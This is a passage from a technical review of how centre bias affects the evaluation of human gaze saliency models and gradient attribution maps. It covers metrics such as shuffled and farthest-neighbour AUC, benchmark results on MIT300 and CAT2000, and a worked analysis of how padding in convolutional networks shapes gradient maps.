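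A map not meant as a probability distribution must therefore be converted into one first. In the 2014 paper, Kümmerer and colleagues passed each model's values through an increasing function fitted to make the fixations as probable as possible. This keeps the order of the values and so does not affect AUC. They could also multiply the result by a fitted centre bias and blur the map. A positive gain normally means that the map predicts the targets better than position does, but if the centre bias is included, it means only that the map adds something to position, which is easier to achieve. A map with no useful content could then score about zero, since the fitting could flatten it and leave only the centre bias.

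### Does shuffled AUC punish the centre too much?

Shuffled AUC avoids the trouble with zeros, but the main objection to it is that it overcorrects for centre bias. If people looked at a face in the middle of the picture, a map that marks the face is right. But most of the controls, taken from other images, also lie near the middle, where the map is bright, so the correct prediction scores not much above chance. Bylinskii and colleagues conclude that the metric penalises maps that include centre bias rather than treating them neutrally. Information gain is milder, because a map that agrees with the centre prior at a central target scores zero for that target and is not penalised.

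A map can also get an undeservedly high shuffled AUC by avoiding the centre. Jia and Bruce show images where people looked near the centre but the map was bright towards the edges. Two of these maps still scored 0.540 and 0.445, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, because few controls fell in the areas that the maps wrongly marked.

Their alternative is farthest-neighbour AUC, which chooses the controls separately for each image:

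1. Smooth the image's fixations into a fixation map.
2. Correlate it with the fixation map of every other image in the dataset.
3. Keep the few images whose maps are least similar. Jia and Bruce used five.
4. Draw as many controls from those images' fixations as there are targets, and compute AUC as usual.

The controls come from real fixations, so they are still biased towards the centre overall, but most of them fall away from the places where people looked in this image. For large datasets, a faster version uses the first images it finds with a negative correlation. If step 3 kept all the other images, the result would be shuffled AUC.

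The scores of the two wrong maps fell to 0.379 and 0.285 on the new metric. For two pictures with central fixations and reasonable predictions, the scores rose from 0.573 to 0.762 and from 0.665 to 0.867. Jia and Bruce picked these cases because the metrics disagreed most on them, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common it is.

Farthest-neighbour AUC, however, gives some credit for centre bias. On the Toronto dataset, a map of the centre alone scored 0.515 on shuffled AUC and 0.607 on farthest-neighbour AUC. If people looked at the middle of a picture, its farthest neighbours are pictures where they looked elsewhere, so a centred blob can tell those locations apart. A farthest-neighbour score of 0.6 is therefore not evidence that a map reflects image content. Anyone who uses this metric has to score the centre map too and compare the results, whereas with shuffled AUC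 the centre's score is close to 0.5 by design.

*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* had offered a different answer two years earlier. Kümmerer and colleagues argue that the problem is using the same map for every metric. They say a model should output a probability for each location, and researchers should then derive the map with the highest expected score on each metric. For standard AUC and information gain, that map is the probability distribution itself. For CC, it is a blurred version, because CC compares the map with blurred fixations. For shuffled AUC, it is the distribution divided by the centre bias, p(x | I) / b(x).

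In the five-position example, if the map's probabilities are exactly right, 30 percent of the targets are at position 4, and likewise for the other positions. The original map then scores 0.68 on AUC and 0.53 on shuffled AUC. Dividing it by the centre prior gives (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.5, 1), which moves the peak from position 3 to position 4. The divided map scores 0.62 on AUC and 0.58 on shuffled AUC. Each map scores higher on one of the metrics, although both are based on the same target probabilities.

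Kümmerer and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger simulation, with 1,000 sets of 100 fixations drawn from a known distribution. No single map was best on all seven metrics. When they derived the right map for each metric from each of six real gaze models, the metrics ranked the models the same way. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) adopted the approach for its own evaluation. On this view, a model that includes the centre bias can still score well on shuffled AUC if the bias is removed from the map used for that metric.

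Jia and Bruce object that this approach assumes every metric is reasonable, which is the point they dispute. The division also does not fully resolve their complaint about central targets. A face in the middle keeps its peak after the division if the model gives it more probability than the centre prior does, but the controls still cluster near it and lower the score. Some of this is unavoidable because a central target is weak evidence for content when position alone would have predicted it.

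Dividing by the centre bias can also remove signal that comes from image content. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge point out that image content explains part of a dataset's centre bias, and a model that predicts gaze from content has already accounted for that part. Their gaze model therefore includes a weight that can reduce the added centre bias, with a separate value for each dataset.

The 2018 proposal is harder to apply to attribution maps. It derives the right map for each metric from a probability distribution, but gradient and Grad-CAM maps are not probabilities, so someone must first fit a conversion. The ranking metrics, AUC and shuffled AUC, do not need one. In a cautious comparison, one would report both for the attribution map and the centre map on the same images, and add information gain only with a description of the conversion, including whether it contains its own centre bias.

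## Does position predict human gaze better than image features?

Gaze saliency models used to be hard to compare because researchers tested each new one on new images. *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations* (Judd, Durand and Torralba, 2012) therefore scored ten models on the same 300 photographs, using the eye movements of 39 people. It also scored a Gaussian at the centre of the frame, which was stretched to the image's proportions but otherwise ignored the image. Clarke and Tatler point out that only two of the ten models beat this Gaussian.

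Researchers still use these photographs, now called MIT300. On the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark's *Leaderboard MIT300*, the centre baseline has an AUC of 0.783, compared with 0.806 for GBVS (graph-based visual saliency) and 0.810 for a model that Judd and others published in 2009. But Rahman and Bruce found a strong built-in centre bias in GBVS, and the 2009 model includes one explicitly. The two models' higher scores therefore show only that content and position together predict gaze better than position alone.

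Clarke and Tatler add that the 2012 comparison may have made the models look better than they are, because the stretched Gaussian's shape had no empirical basis. A Gaussian that fits people's fixations better would be harder to beat, which matters when the leads are this small. The leaderboard's baseline doesn't need this correction, because its shape comes from people's fixations on the other photographs.

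### Each model against its own average

Hayes and Henderson (2020), in *Center bias outperforms image salience but not semantics in accounting for attention*, used a mean-map baseline instead of a Gaussian. They wanted to know how much of a model's success comes from scene features and how much from the model's fixed preference for certain positions.

They chose three models that use only low-level features, such as colour and contrast, and don't recognise objects. Two of them, GBVS and a blurred version of Itti and colleagues' model, detect local differences in colour, brightness and edge orientation. The third is "attention by information maximization", or AIM (unrelated to the bird classifier of the same name). It gives high values to regions whose features are improbable and therefore carry more information.

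Hayes and Henderson computed each model's baseline by running the model on 459 photographs from another collection, rescaling every map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and averaging the maps. All three averages were brighter in the middle. Compared with GBVS, the Itti model scored 17.3 percent lower on the study's measure of centre bias, and AIM scored 47.4 percent lower.

The eye movements came from students who looked at each scene for 12 seconds. One group of 65 tried to memorise 40 scenes, and another group of 50 rated how much they liked 50 scenes. A third group of 38 searched for small letters "L" hidden in some of the pictures. The search analysis used only pictures without a letter, which were the same 40 scenes the first group memorised. The centre bias was strongest during memorisation, 3 percent weaker in the rating task and 18 percent weaker in the search task. *Emergent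 Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that fixations were somewhat farther from the centre in search than in free viewing.

Hayes and Henderson scored each predictor by the share of variance it explained in the scene's fixation map, measured as the squared correlation between the two (R²). The table shows how many percentage points each predictor scored above or below the mean-map baseline.

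| Predictor | Memorising | Rating | Searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBVS | −8.1 | −13.3 | +4.8 |
| Itti model with blur | −25.5 | −25.8 | +6.8 |
| AIM | −33.2 | −32.5 | +5.3 |
| Meaning maps (average) | +9.7 | +10.3 | +10.0 |

In the first two tasks, every model predicted gaze worse than the mean of its own maps for unrelated photographs, by an average of 23 points. The mean maps also did better on the first few fixations, which contradicts the idea that low-level features guide the eyes early on and lose their influence later. In the search task, the full models had a small advantage that grew over the viewing time.

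The meaning maps in the last row come from human ratings of small pieces of each scene, and they beat the baseline in all three tasks. Hayes and Henderson concluded that theories based on low-level features generalise poorly to real scenes and fail to account for the meaning of the scene.

### The advantage of a smooth map

Low-level features may still carry information about gaze despite the losses in the table. Averaging 459 maps cancels whatever differs between them, so the mean map is much smoother than the map of any single scene, and fixation maps are smooth too. Unlike the mean map, a single scene's map has many small peaks where nobody looked, and each one lowers its correlation with the fixation map.

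A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's map is the sum of its mean map b and a part s that is specific to the scene, and that b and s are uncorrelated. Their correlations with the fixation map are r_b and r_s, and their standard deviations are σ_b and σ_s. The correlation of the full map is then

r = (σ_b r_b + σ_s r_s) / √(σ_b² + σ_s²)

If the weights of the two parts could be chosen freely, the R² would be r_b² + r_s², which is never lower than the mean map's own R². The correlations in the next table are invented, and the scene-specific part's correlation with gaze is 0.2 in every row.

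| Central bias in gaze | r_b | σ_s / σ_b | R² of mean map | R² of full map | R² with the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Weak | 0.3 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.13 |

With the best weights, the features add 4 points in every row. But the full map loses to the mean map by 4 or 16 points when gaze is very central, and beats it when gaze is less central. Hayes and Henderson's results follow the same pattern. AIM has the weakest centre bias, so the scene-specific part makes up more of its maps, and they give this as the reason for its large losses. The weak bias does not hurt AIM's mean map in the same way, because correlation ignores contrast and a faint bump scores as well as a bright one. The models' success in the search task does not necessarily mean that features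 attracted more gaze there, since less central gaze would be enough to produce it.

The algebra simplifies the actual study. Hayes and Henderson also adjusted each model's map so that its values had the same distribution as the fixation map's, but the formula leaves out this step.

The way a map is processed can change its score considerably. The MIT300 leaderboard lists two versions of the 1998 model by Itti and colleagues. Maps from one software package have an AUC of 0.543, barely better than guessing, while maps from the package that Hayes and Henderson used score 0.781. The packages may differ in more than smoothing, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of blur alone, but it shows that a low score for one version of a model is poor evidence against the features the model uses.

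### Position and features in one model

A fairer test puts position and features into the same model and measures what the features add. In 2017, Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz proposed doing this with generalised linear mixed models, a method that Hayes and Henderson mention as another way to measure the role of centre bias. Such a regression can include a location's distance from the centre and its value on the saliency map as separate predictors. The coefficient for the saliency value then describes how that value relates to gaze among locations equally far from the centre. The regression can also allow for differences between viewers and between scenes.

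Kümmerer and colleagues (2014) address the same problem with an information-theoretic comparison. Their conversion of model outputs to probabilities could include blur and a fitted centre bias, so models were not penalised merely because their maps were too sharp or not central enough. They found that the leading models of the time captured only a third of the explainable spatial information. Since about 1.2 bits per fixation could be explained beyond position, a third is roughly 0.4 bits. On geometric average, the models therefore assigned fixated locations about 1.3 times the probability that the position baseline did. This contribution from the image is modest, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that these models predicted only the centre.

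A later model, ICF, gives a similar figure for low-level features alone. It combines simple measures of brightness and contrast with a centre bias, and its information gain over the centre baseline on MIT300 is 0.41 bits.

### Do meaning maps explain the rest?

Meaning maps are built from people's judgements. Hayes and Henderson cut the scenes into 31,824 overlapping circular patches, 87 or 207 pixels wide. They had 369 people rate the patches on a six-point scale for how informative or recognisable they were, without seeing the scenes they came from. Three people rated each patch. Hayes and Henderson then averaged and smoothed the ratings to make a map for each scene.

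Hayes and Henderson multiplied the meaning maps by each saliency model's centre bias before comparing them with the baselines. This was reasonable because the saliency models already had that bias built in. But the gain of about 10 points is therefore the advantage of meaning and position over position alone, and does not show that meaning without position would beat the centre. The large overlapping patches also make a meaning map fairly smooth, so part of its lead over the saliency models might have the same cause as the mean map's lead.

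Peacock, Hayes and Henderson (2020), in *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience*, used the method of Rothkegel and colleagues to try to reduce the central bias in people's gaze instead of adjusting the maps. Thirty students began each trial by looking at a cross away from the centre, and had to keep looking at it for half a second after the scene appeared. They then viewed the scene freely for eight seconds. The same research group had already used the 20 scenes in an experiment with a central starting point.

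The next table shows the variance in fixations that each type of map explained in the two experiments. GBVS was the only saliency model.

| Maps | Central start | Start away from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, with centre bias | 39% | 40% |
| GBVS, with centre bias | 24% | 26% |
| Meaning, without centre bias | 33% | 33% |
| GBVS, without centre bias | 8% | 7% |

The new starting point made almost no difference. Peacock and colleagues conclude that centre bias does not explain the advantage of meaning maps, and the results fit that conclusion. But the test was not very severe, because the method only weakened the central bias, reducing the density of fixations near the centre by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The result was also less clear when meaning maps without centre bias were compared with GBVS with its centre bias, which put the meaning maps at a disadvantage. The meaning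 maps explained 33 percent of the variance and GBVS explained 26 percent, but the confidence interval for the difference just included zero.

In the table, removing the centre bias from GBVS lowered the variance it explained from 26 to 7 percent, so most of its success depended on position. The remaining 7 percent may slightly overestimate what the features contribute, because a squared correlation can't be negative and so its average is positive even by chance.

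To account for both chance and smoothness, Peacock and colleagues also correlated each map with the fixations on its own scene and with those on the 19 other scenes. A map is equally smooth in both comparisons, and its fixed preference for the centre should help it about equally in both. On average, R² was higher for a map's own scene by 0.12 for GBVS and by 0.23 for meaning maps. The feature-based maps therefore contained information about the particular scene, though about half as much as the meaning maps on this measure.

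Most of that information overlapped with meaning. After Peacock and colleagues removed the overlap, GBVS alone explained only 2 percent of the variance, whereas meaning alone explained 16 percent with centre-biased maps and 28 percent with maps that had no centre bias. The overlap may arise because meaningful objects often stand out in colour or contrast too. If so, low-level features can predict where people look without causing them to look there.

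Meaning maps also have a weakness, because people rate the patches out of context. A hand looks the same in a patch whether it is giving something away or stealing it. Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps*, tested several models on 18 pairs of pictures that look similar but show different situations. People looked at quite different places in the two pictures of a pair, and the median correlation between their fixation maps was only 0.25. The median correlation between a model's maps for the two pictures was 0.76 for a model that predicts meaning-map ratings, 0.90 for GBVS, and 0.95 for DeepGaze IIE, a neural network trained on human fixations.

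Wen and colleagues propose an alternative that removes one object at a time and has a language model describe the scene again. The more the description changes, the higher the object's value. The maps from two versions of this method had median correlations of 0.50 and 0.55 within the pairs, which are closer to the human figure but still twice as high.

These results are only indirect evidence against meaning maps, because the model's predicted ratings may differ from real ones. A centre bias shared by all of a model's maps would also raise the correlations, and subtracting the model's mean map first would show by how much. On another 40 pictures, viewed by 6,720 people, the object the predicted meaning maps ranked highest held people's gaze about as long as the object chosen by one version of the new method. A map can therefore predict gaze well on average and still miss a change in what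 the scene means.

### How far current models exceed the centre

The best gaze saliency models now use features from large neural networks trained to recognise images. A small additional network learns from recorded fixations which of these features attract the eye, and the model combines the result with a centre bias. The next table compares some of these models with older ones on two test sets, MIT300 and CAT2000. Most of the MIT300 scores come from the leaderboard above, and most of the CAT2000 scores come from the CAT2000 leaderboard on the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark. The gain is the information gain over the centre baseline in bits per fixation, which the benchmark gives only for models that output probabilities. The scores for DeepGaze MSDB, the 2025 model by Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, come from their paper.

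| Predictor | AUC on MIT300 | Gain on MIT300 | AUC on CAT2000 | Gain on CAT2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 0.762 | – | 0.755 | – |
| Centre baseline | 0.783 | 0 | 0.845 | 0 |
| GBVS | 0.806 | – | 0.798 | – |
| ICF | 0.833 | 0.41 | 0.856 | −0.02 |
| DeepGaze I | 0.843 | 0.48 | 0.852 | −0.15 |
| SalGAN | 0.850 | – | 0.809 | – |
| DeepGaze IIE | 0.883 | 1.07 | 0.869 | 0.19 |
| DeepGaze MSDB | 0.894 | 1.25 | 0.885 | 0.49 |

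The centre is a much stronger baseline on CAT2000 than on MIT300. GBVS beats it by 0.023 on MIT300 but falls short of it by 0.047 on CAT2000. SalGAN, a neural network, also scores above the baseline on MIT300 and below it on CAT2000. Of the 29 models on the CAT2000 leaderboard, 21 have a lower AUC than the centre baseline, compared with 11 of 39 on MIT300. A claim that a model beats the centre is therefore incomplete without the name of the dataset.

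The 21 models that predict gaze less well than position does still capture some information about the images. Their shuffled AUCs range from 0.545 to 0.647, above the 0.5 expected from the centre alone. Jia and Bruce's criticism of shuffled AUC calls for some caution, but the scores support the objection to Hayes and Henderson's inference, since a model can do worse than position and still capture image information.

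On CAT2000, DeepGaze I and ICF rank locations better than the centre baseline does, but their information gain is negative. On average, they assign lower probabilities to the fixated locations than the baseline does. Both models would look successful in a study that reported only AUC.

The newest model in the table clearly shows that image content improves gaze prediction beyond position alone. Its gain of 1.25 bits means that its probability at fixated locations is 2.4 times the baseline's on geometric average. The factor is 1.4 on CAT2000 and 2.1 on a third test set, COCO-Freeview. The low-level models in the 2012 benchmark often predicted gaze worse than a central blob, but that result does not carry over to models that can use objects, faces and text.

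Little room for improvement remains on these test sets. Agrawal and colleagues estimate that a perfect prediction from other viewers' fixations would gain 1.45 bits on MIT300, 0.59 on CAT2000 and 1.14 on COCO-Freeview. By their figures, DeepGaze MSDB achieves between 87 and 94 percent of those gains. Its worst remaining errors on single images involve content, including paintings, road markings that stand out only because of the scene around them, and an artist's name on a small ticket, where the model predicts more fixations on larger lettering.

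*DeepGaze3.5-VL* (Agrawal, Bethge and Kümmerer, 2026) reports an even larger gain of 2.18 bits on MIT1003, but part of that gain comes from the sequence of eye movements and not from the image. The model predicts each fixation from the ones before it. Because most eye movements are short, the last fixation is a strong predictor of the next, whatever the picture shows. A fixed centre baseline doesn't use this information. The saccadic flow baseline of Clarke and colleagues, which also uses the previous fixation, would be a closer match.

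### Different datasets, different centre biases

How well a model does against a centre baseline also depends on whether its centre bias fits the dataset. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge trained models on one of five eye-tracking datasets and tested them on the others. These models' information gain was more than 40 percent lower than that of a model trained on all five. Models trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth still had 58 percent of that shortfall.

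To fix this, they gave each dataset fewer than 20 parameters of its own. These control the shape and weight of the centre bias, the sizes at which the model analyses the image, the spread of fixations around objects and the strength of the preference for salient things. Fitting only these parameters to the new dataset removed 76 percent of the remaining shortfall. Fifty images were nearly enough for the full benefit. The centre bias and the analysis sizes contributed about equally and accounted for much of the improvement.

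Among the three benchmark sets, the effect was largest on CAT2000. A model not trained on this dataset beat the centre baseline by 0.20 bits, and adapting a few of its parameters raised the gain to 0.43 bits. On MIT300, the same step raised the gain only from 1.20 to 1.24 bits. SALICON, a separate dataset, records mouse movements instead of eye movements. The unadapted model scored 0.03 bits below the centre baseline on SALICON, but adaptation raised its score to 0.26 bits above the baseline. Adaptation did not change the network that evaluates image content, so the negative score came from the wrong settings for the experiment, not from a failure to learn anything about what attracts people's attention.

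A poor baseline can also distort the comparison. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge found that a centred Gaussian often misses structure in where people look, and that a baseline estimated from all the fixations in a dataset usually predicts fixations better. With only a few images, however, the estimated baseline can be worse than the Gaussian, so they recommend a mixture of both for small samples. In 2023 the benchmark's organisers, Kümmerer and colleagues, corrected its information gains for CAT2000 because they had subtracted the wrong baseline score.

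A model without separate settings for each dataset also did better on familiar datasets than on new ones. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge suggest that it had learned to recognise which dataset an image came from and adjust its predictions to match. They think it might, for example, construct a centre bias from artefacts near the image border in the underlying networks' features. They did not test this explanation.

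## Why might a gradient map favour the centre whatever the image shows?

A convolutional network can favour the centre of its input without having learned anything about photographs. A pixel near the border influences the class score along fewer paths through the layers than a pixel in the middle does. Working through a small network by hand shows how this could make a gradient map brighter in the centre.

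### Counting the paths

One example is a strip of seven pixels and a layer that replaces each value with a weighted sum of itself and its two neighbours. Zero padding puts a zero beyond each end, so the output is also seven positions long. After the last layer, the network sums the values at all seven positions to get the score, which matches global average pooling apart from a constant factor.

With one layer, a pixel in the middle contributes to three positions and a pixel at either end to two. With more layers, the number of paths from a pixel to the output is the sum of the path counts of the positions it feeds into. In a two-layer network, the end pixel feeds into an end position with two paths and a neighbour with three, so it has five.

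| Layers | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

A path can go left, go right or stay put in each layer, so each pixel has 27 possible paths over three layers. None of the paths from the middle pixel leave the strip, but 14 of those from an end pixel do. Those 14 contribute nothing to the gradient, because the padding is zero whatever the pixel's value.

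In two dimensions, with three-by-three windows, a pixel's path count is its row count multiplied by its column count. After three layers, a corner pixel of a seven-by-seven image has 13 × 13 = 169 paths, or 23 percent of the central pixel's 729.

### From paths to gradients

More paths do not guarantee a larger gradient, because negative weights can make contributions cancel. But in a linear network with one channel and random weights, the expected squared gradient is exactly proportional to the number of paths.

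Let gₚ(i) be the derivative of the score with respect to position i after layer p. Suppose the layer's weights w₋₁, w₀ and w₁ are independent, with mean 0 and variance C. The chain rule gives

gₚ₋₁(i) = w₋₁ gₚ(i + 1) + w₀ gₚ(i) + w₁ gₚ(i − 1)

where any term outside the strip is zero. Squaring the right-hand side produces cross terms that contain products such as w₋₁w₀. Their average is zero, because the weights are independent of each other and of the later layers that determine gₚ. Only the squares remain:

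E[gₚ₋₁(i)²] = C (E[gₚ(i + 1)²] + E[gₚ(i)²] + E[gₚ(i − 1)²])

This is the rule for adding up paths, with an extra factor of C. The score is a plain sum, so the gradient at every position after the last layer is 1. With n layers and N(i) paths from pixel i, the result is

E[g₀(i)²] = Cⁿ N(i)

Gradient maps usually show absolute values instead of squares, which weakens the contrast between the middle and end pixels. After three layers, the end pixel has 48 percent of the middle pixel's expected squared gradient, but its typical gradient (the square root) is 69 percent as large.

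The result is an average over many sets of random weights, so it may not hold for a particular network. For example, if a single layer has the weights 1, 1 and −1, the gradient is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 at an interior pixel, 2 at one end pixel and 0 at the other.

As the number of layers grows, the profile approaches half a sine wave, sin(πi/8) for pixels i = 1 to 7. Adding each value to its two neighbours multiplies the whole wave by 1 + 2cos(π/8) and leaves its shape unchanged. This also holds at the end pixels, because the wave is zero at positions 0 and 8, where the padding is. The values are 0.38, 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38, so the expected squared gradient at each end pixel is 0.38 times that at the centre.

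This shape would take far more layers to form on a wide strip. Each layer extends the border's influence by one position, so three layers affect only three pixels at each end of a 224-pixel row. But real networks shrink their feature maps with depth. In a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, the last maps are only seven positions wide for a 224-pixel-wide image.

### Changing the border

The boundary causes the centre bias, and zero padding is only one way of treating it. Without padding, the strip shrinks by two positions per layer, and the counts after one layer are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. The next table compares several boundary treatments after two layers, with squared gradients in units of C².

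| Treatment of the border | Paths from each pixel | Expected squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 | The same |
| One zero at each end | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 | The same |
| Two zeros at each end (the strip grows) | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | The same |
| Wrap-around | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | The same |
| Copy of the end pixel | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 19, 11, 9, 9, 9, 11, 19 |
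| Copy of the end pixel's neighbour | 6, 11, 10, 9, 10, 11, 6 | 8, 17, 12, 9, 12, 17, 8 |

Removing the zero padding makes the gradient more central, and doubling it makes the gradient flat. Wrap-around padding has the same flattening effect because it treats the two ends of the strip as neighbours, which leaves no border. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues note in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* that networks rarely use doubled padding because it enlarges the output at every layer. *Convolution can incur foveation effects*, an interactive exhibit by Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues (2021), shows how different kinds of padding remove or worsen the imbalance.

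Copying the end pixel gives every pixel the same number of paths, but as Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues point out, the weights aren't applied equally often to the border pixels. In the first layer of the strip, one weight multiplies the end pixel twice, once directly and once through its copy. Two contributions with the same weight reinforce each other more often than two with independent weights, so in this simple network the squared gradient is larger at the border than in the middle.

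Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, provide indirect evidence from trained networks. They trained 20-layer ResNets with four kinds of padding on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and recorded where adversarial attacks altered the images. These attacks search for small changes that flip the predicted label. Attacks with a limit on the overall size of their changes mostly altered the centre. One strong gradient-based attack of this kind also made more changes at the border under the two copying methods, which fits the table.

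But the concentration in the centre had a similar shape for all four kinds of padding, including wrap-around, which gives every pixel the same path count. Border effects alone therefore can't explain it. Gavrikov and Keuper note that the objects in CIFAR-10 are usually well centred, which is the more likely reason. An attack also differs from a gradient map because it takes many steps and keeps only the changes that help to flip the label.

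### Gaussian receptive fields

Without padding, the numbers 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 also count the paths from seven pixels to a single position three layers up. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this pattern in general. The theoretical receptive field of a unit is the region of the input that can reach it at all, while its effective receptive field is the part that has a measurable influence. They used the same variance argument and showed that, with depth, the influence approaches a Gaussian around the unit's position. For n layers with windows k pixels wide and equal weights, its standard deviation in pixels is

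σ = √(n(k² − 1) / 12)

Twenty layers with windows three pixels wide give an effective field with a σ of 3.7 pixels, although the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide. The theoretical field grows in proportion to depth, but the effective field grows only with the square root of depth. In simulations, Luo and colleagues measured a growth exponent of 0.56 for the effective field, close to the predicted 0.5.

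This Gaussian does not by itself make a classifier's gradient map central. Luo and colleagues found it at the centre of the image because they computed the gradient of one unit in the middle of the output. Global average pooling adds up the units at all positions, and their overlapping Gaussians sum to a plateau that falls off only near the edges, where paths are missing. In the simple network, the width of the Gaussian roughly indicates how far inwards this falloff reaches.

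Training changes the size of the effective field. When Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet on street scenes, the diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels, out of a theoretical 505. Later measurements also don't fit the square-root rule. In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussians to the effective fields of trained ResNets. From ResNet-50 to the much deeper ResNet-152, the theoretical field grew from 427 to 1,451 pixels, but the standard deviation of the effective field stayed at 60 to 65 pixels. The depth of a trained network therefore does not reliably predict how far a border fade would reach.

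### Path counts in real architectures

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) counted the paths in full-sized networks by setting every weight to 1 and computing the gradient of the summed output. They call the imbalance "foveation", after the fovea, the small central part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The loss of paths was moderate and limited to the periphery with ordinary zero padding, but affected vast areas of the image without padding.

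*Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* gives a formula for the width of the margin in which pixels have fewer than the full number of paths. Each three-by-three convolution with zero padding adds one position to the margin, and each halving of the resolution doubles the width that later layers add in original pixels. For ResNet-50 the margin is 180 pixels wide. The centre of a 224-pixel image is 112 pixels from the border, so no pixel in the image has the full number of paths. For VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers, the formula gives a margin of 118 pixels.

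The margin includes every pixel that is missing even a single path, so its width is a poor guide to the size of the loss. In a count through one row of VGG-19, an end pixel has about 6 percent as many paths as a central one, while a pixel about 28 further in has about three-quarters as many. The count assumes that every pixel in a pooling window is equally likely to be the largest. With random weights, the end pixel's typical gradient would be a quarter of the centre's.

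Path counting therefore predicts a broad, roughly even bright region with a dark border, not a bright spot in the middle. Missing paths are probably not the main cause of a narrow central peak in a gradient map.

The frame may also be lopsided. When a layer moves its window two positions at a time, the last step can fall short of the padding on one side. This happens in ResNets at the standard input size of 224 by 224, where only the padding at the top and left takes effect. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the path counts of ResNet-50 were symmetrical for images 257 pixels wide, but at 256 pixels, the pixels at the bottom and right had fewer paths, which moved the centre of the pattern up and to the left.

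The uneven padding also affected the trained weights, making many of the average filters asymmetrical. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues retrained five classifiers on images enlarged to 225 by 225 without adding image information. The asymmetry largely disappeared, and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. Changing the input size by one pixel is therefore a simple way to check whether a slight asymmetry in a gradient map comes from the padding.

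### What else changes the profile

The strip left out several features of real networks:

- **Channels.** If all weights are independent, extra channels multiply every pixel's expected squared gradient by the same factor, so the profile stays the same.
- **ReLU.** This common nonlinearity replaces negative values with zero, so its derivative is either 0 or 1. Luo and colleagues assume that these derivatives are independent of the weights and the later gradients, in which case they also contribute a constant factor. The assumption is doubtful near the border, where padding changes the activations.
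- **Skip connections.** A ResNet's shortcuts carry values past some layers without moving them sideways. Luo and colleagues found that this makes the effective field smaller, so fewer paths should run off the edge.
- **Stride.** If a three-pixel window moves two pixels at a time, every other pixel falls into two windows and the rest into only one. Kim and colleagues found the resulting checkerboard in the gradients of a trained ResNeXt-101. It is a fine local pattern and does not favour the centre.

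Training is harder to account for, because trained weights are neither independent nor random. *Top-GAP* (2024) measured how strongly the input pixels together influence the centre and the corner of the last feature map. In a zero-padded strip, as many paths lead into each position in the feature map as lead out of the pixel at that position, so the corner should have fewer paths and receive less influence. In the standard trained network, however, the corner and the centre received the same influence. This is evidence that trained networks need not follow the path counts, but it doesn't show which pixels would be bright in a gradient map, because the measurement starts from positions in the feature map.

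### Knowing where the middle is

Zero padding can also give later layers information about position in the image, because the zeros occur only at the border. Path counts do not capture this effect, which could lead a network to learn to rely more on the middle.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether the features of trained classifiers contain information about position. They kept the classifiers' weights fixed and trained a small readout on the features, usually a single convolutional layer without padding, to produce the same map for every photograph, for example a Gaussian in the middle of the frame. Since this target doesn't depend on the photograph's content, the readout can succeed only if the features contain information about position.

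In the follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) trained a five-layer network, VGG-5, separately with each kind of padding. The table shows the rank correlation between the readout's output and the central Gaussian on photographs not used to train the readout.

| Network | Padding | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Readout alone | None | 0.00 |
| VGG16 | Zeros | 0.81 |
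| VGG16 | Zeros in training, then removed | 0.36 |
| ResNet-152 | Zeros | 0.94 |
| VGG-5 | Zeros | 0.59 |
| VGG-5 | Wrap-around | 0.46 |
| VGG-5 | None | 0.43 |
| VGG-5 | Copy of the neighbour (reflect) | 0.41 |
| VGG-5 | Copy of the end pixel (replicate) | 0.40 |

For a plain white image, the correlation was 0.90 with VGG16 and 0.96 with ResNet-152, so the readout did not need image content. In VGG16, position was easier to read from deeper layers, with the correlation rising from 0.24 for the first block of layers to 0.69 for the fifth.

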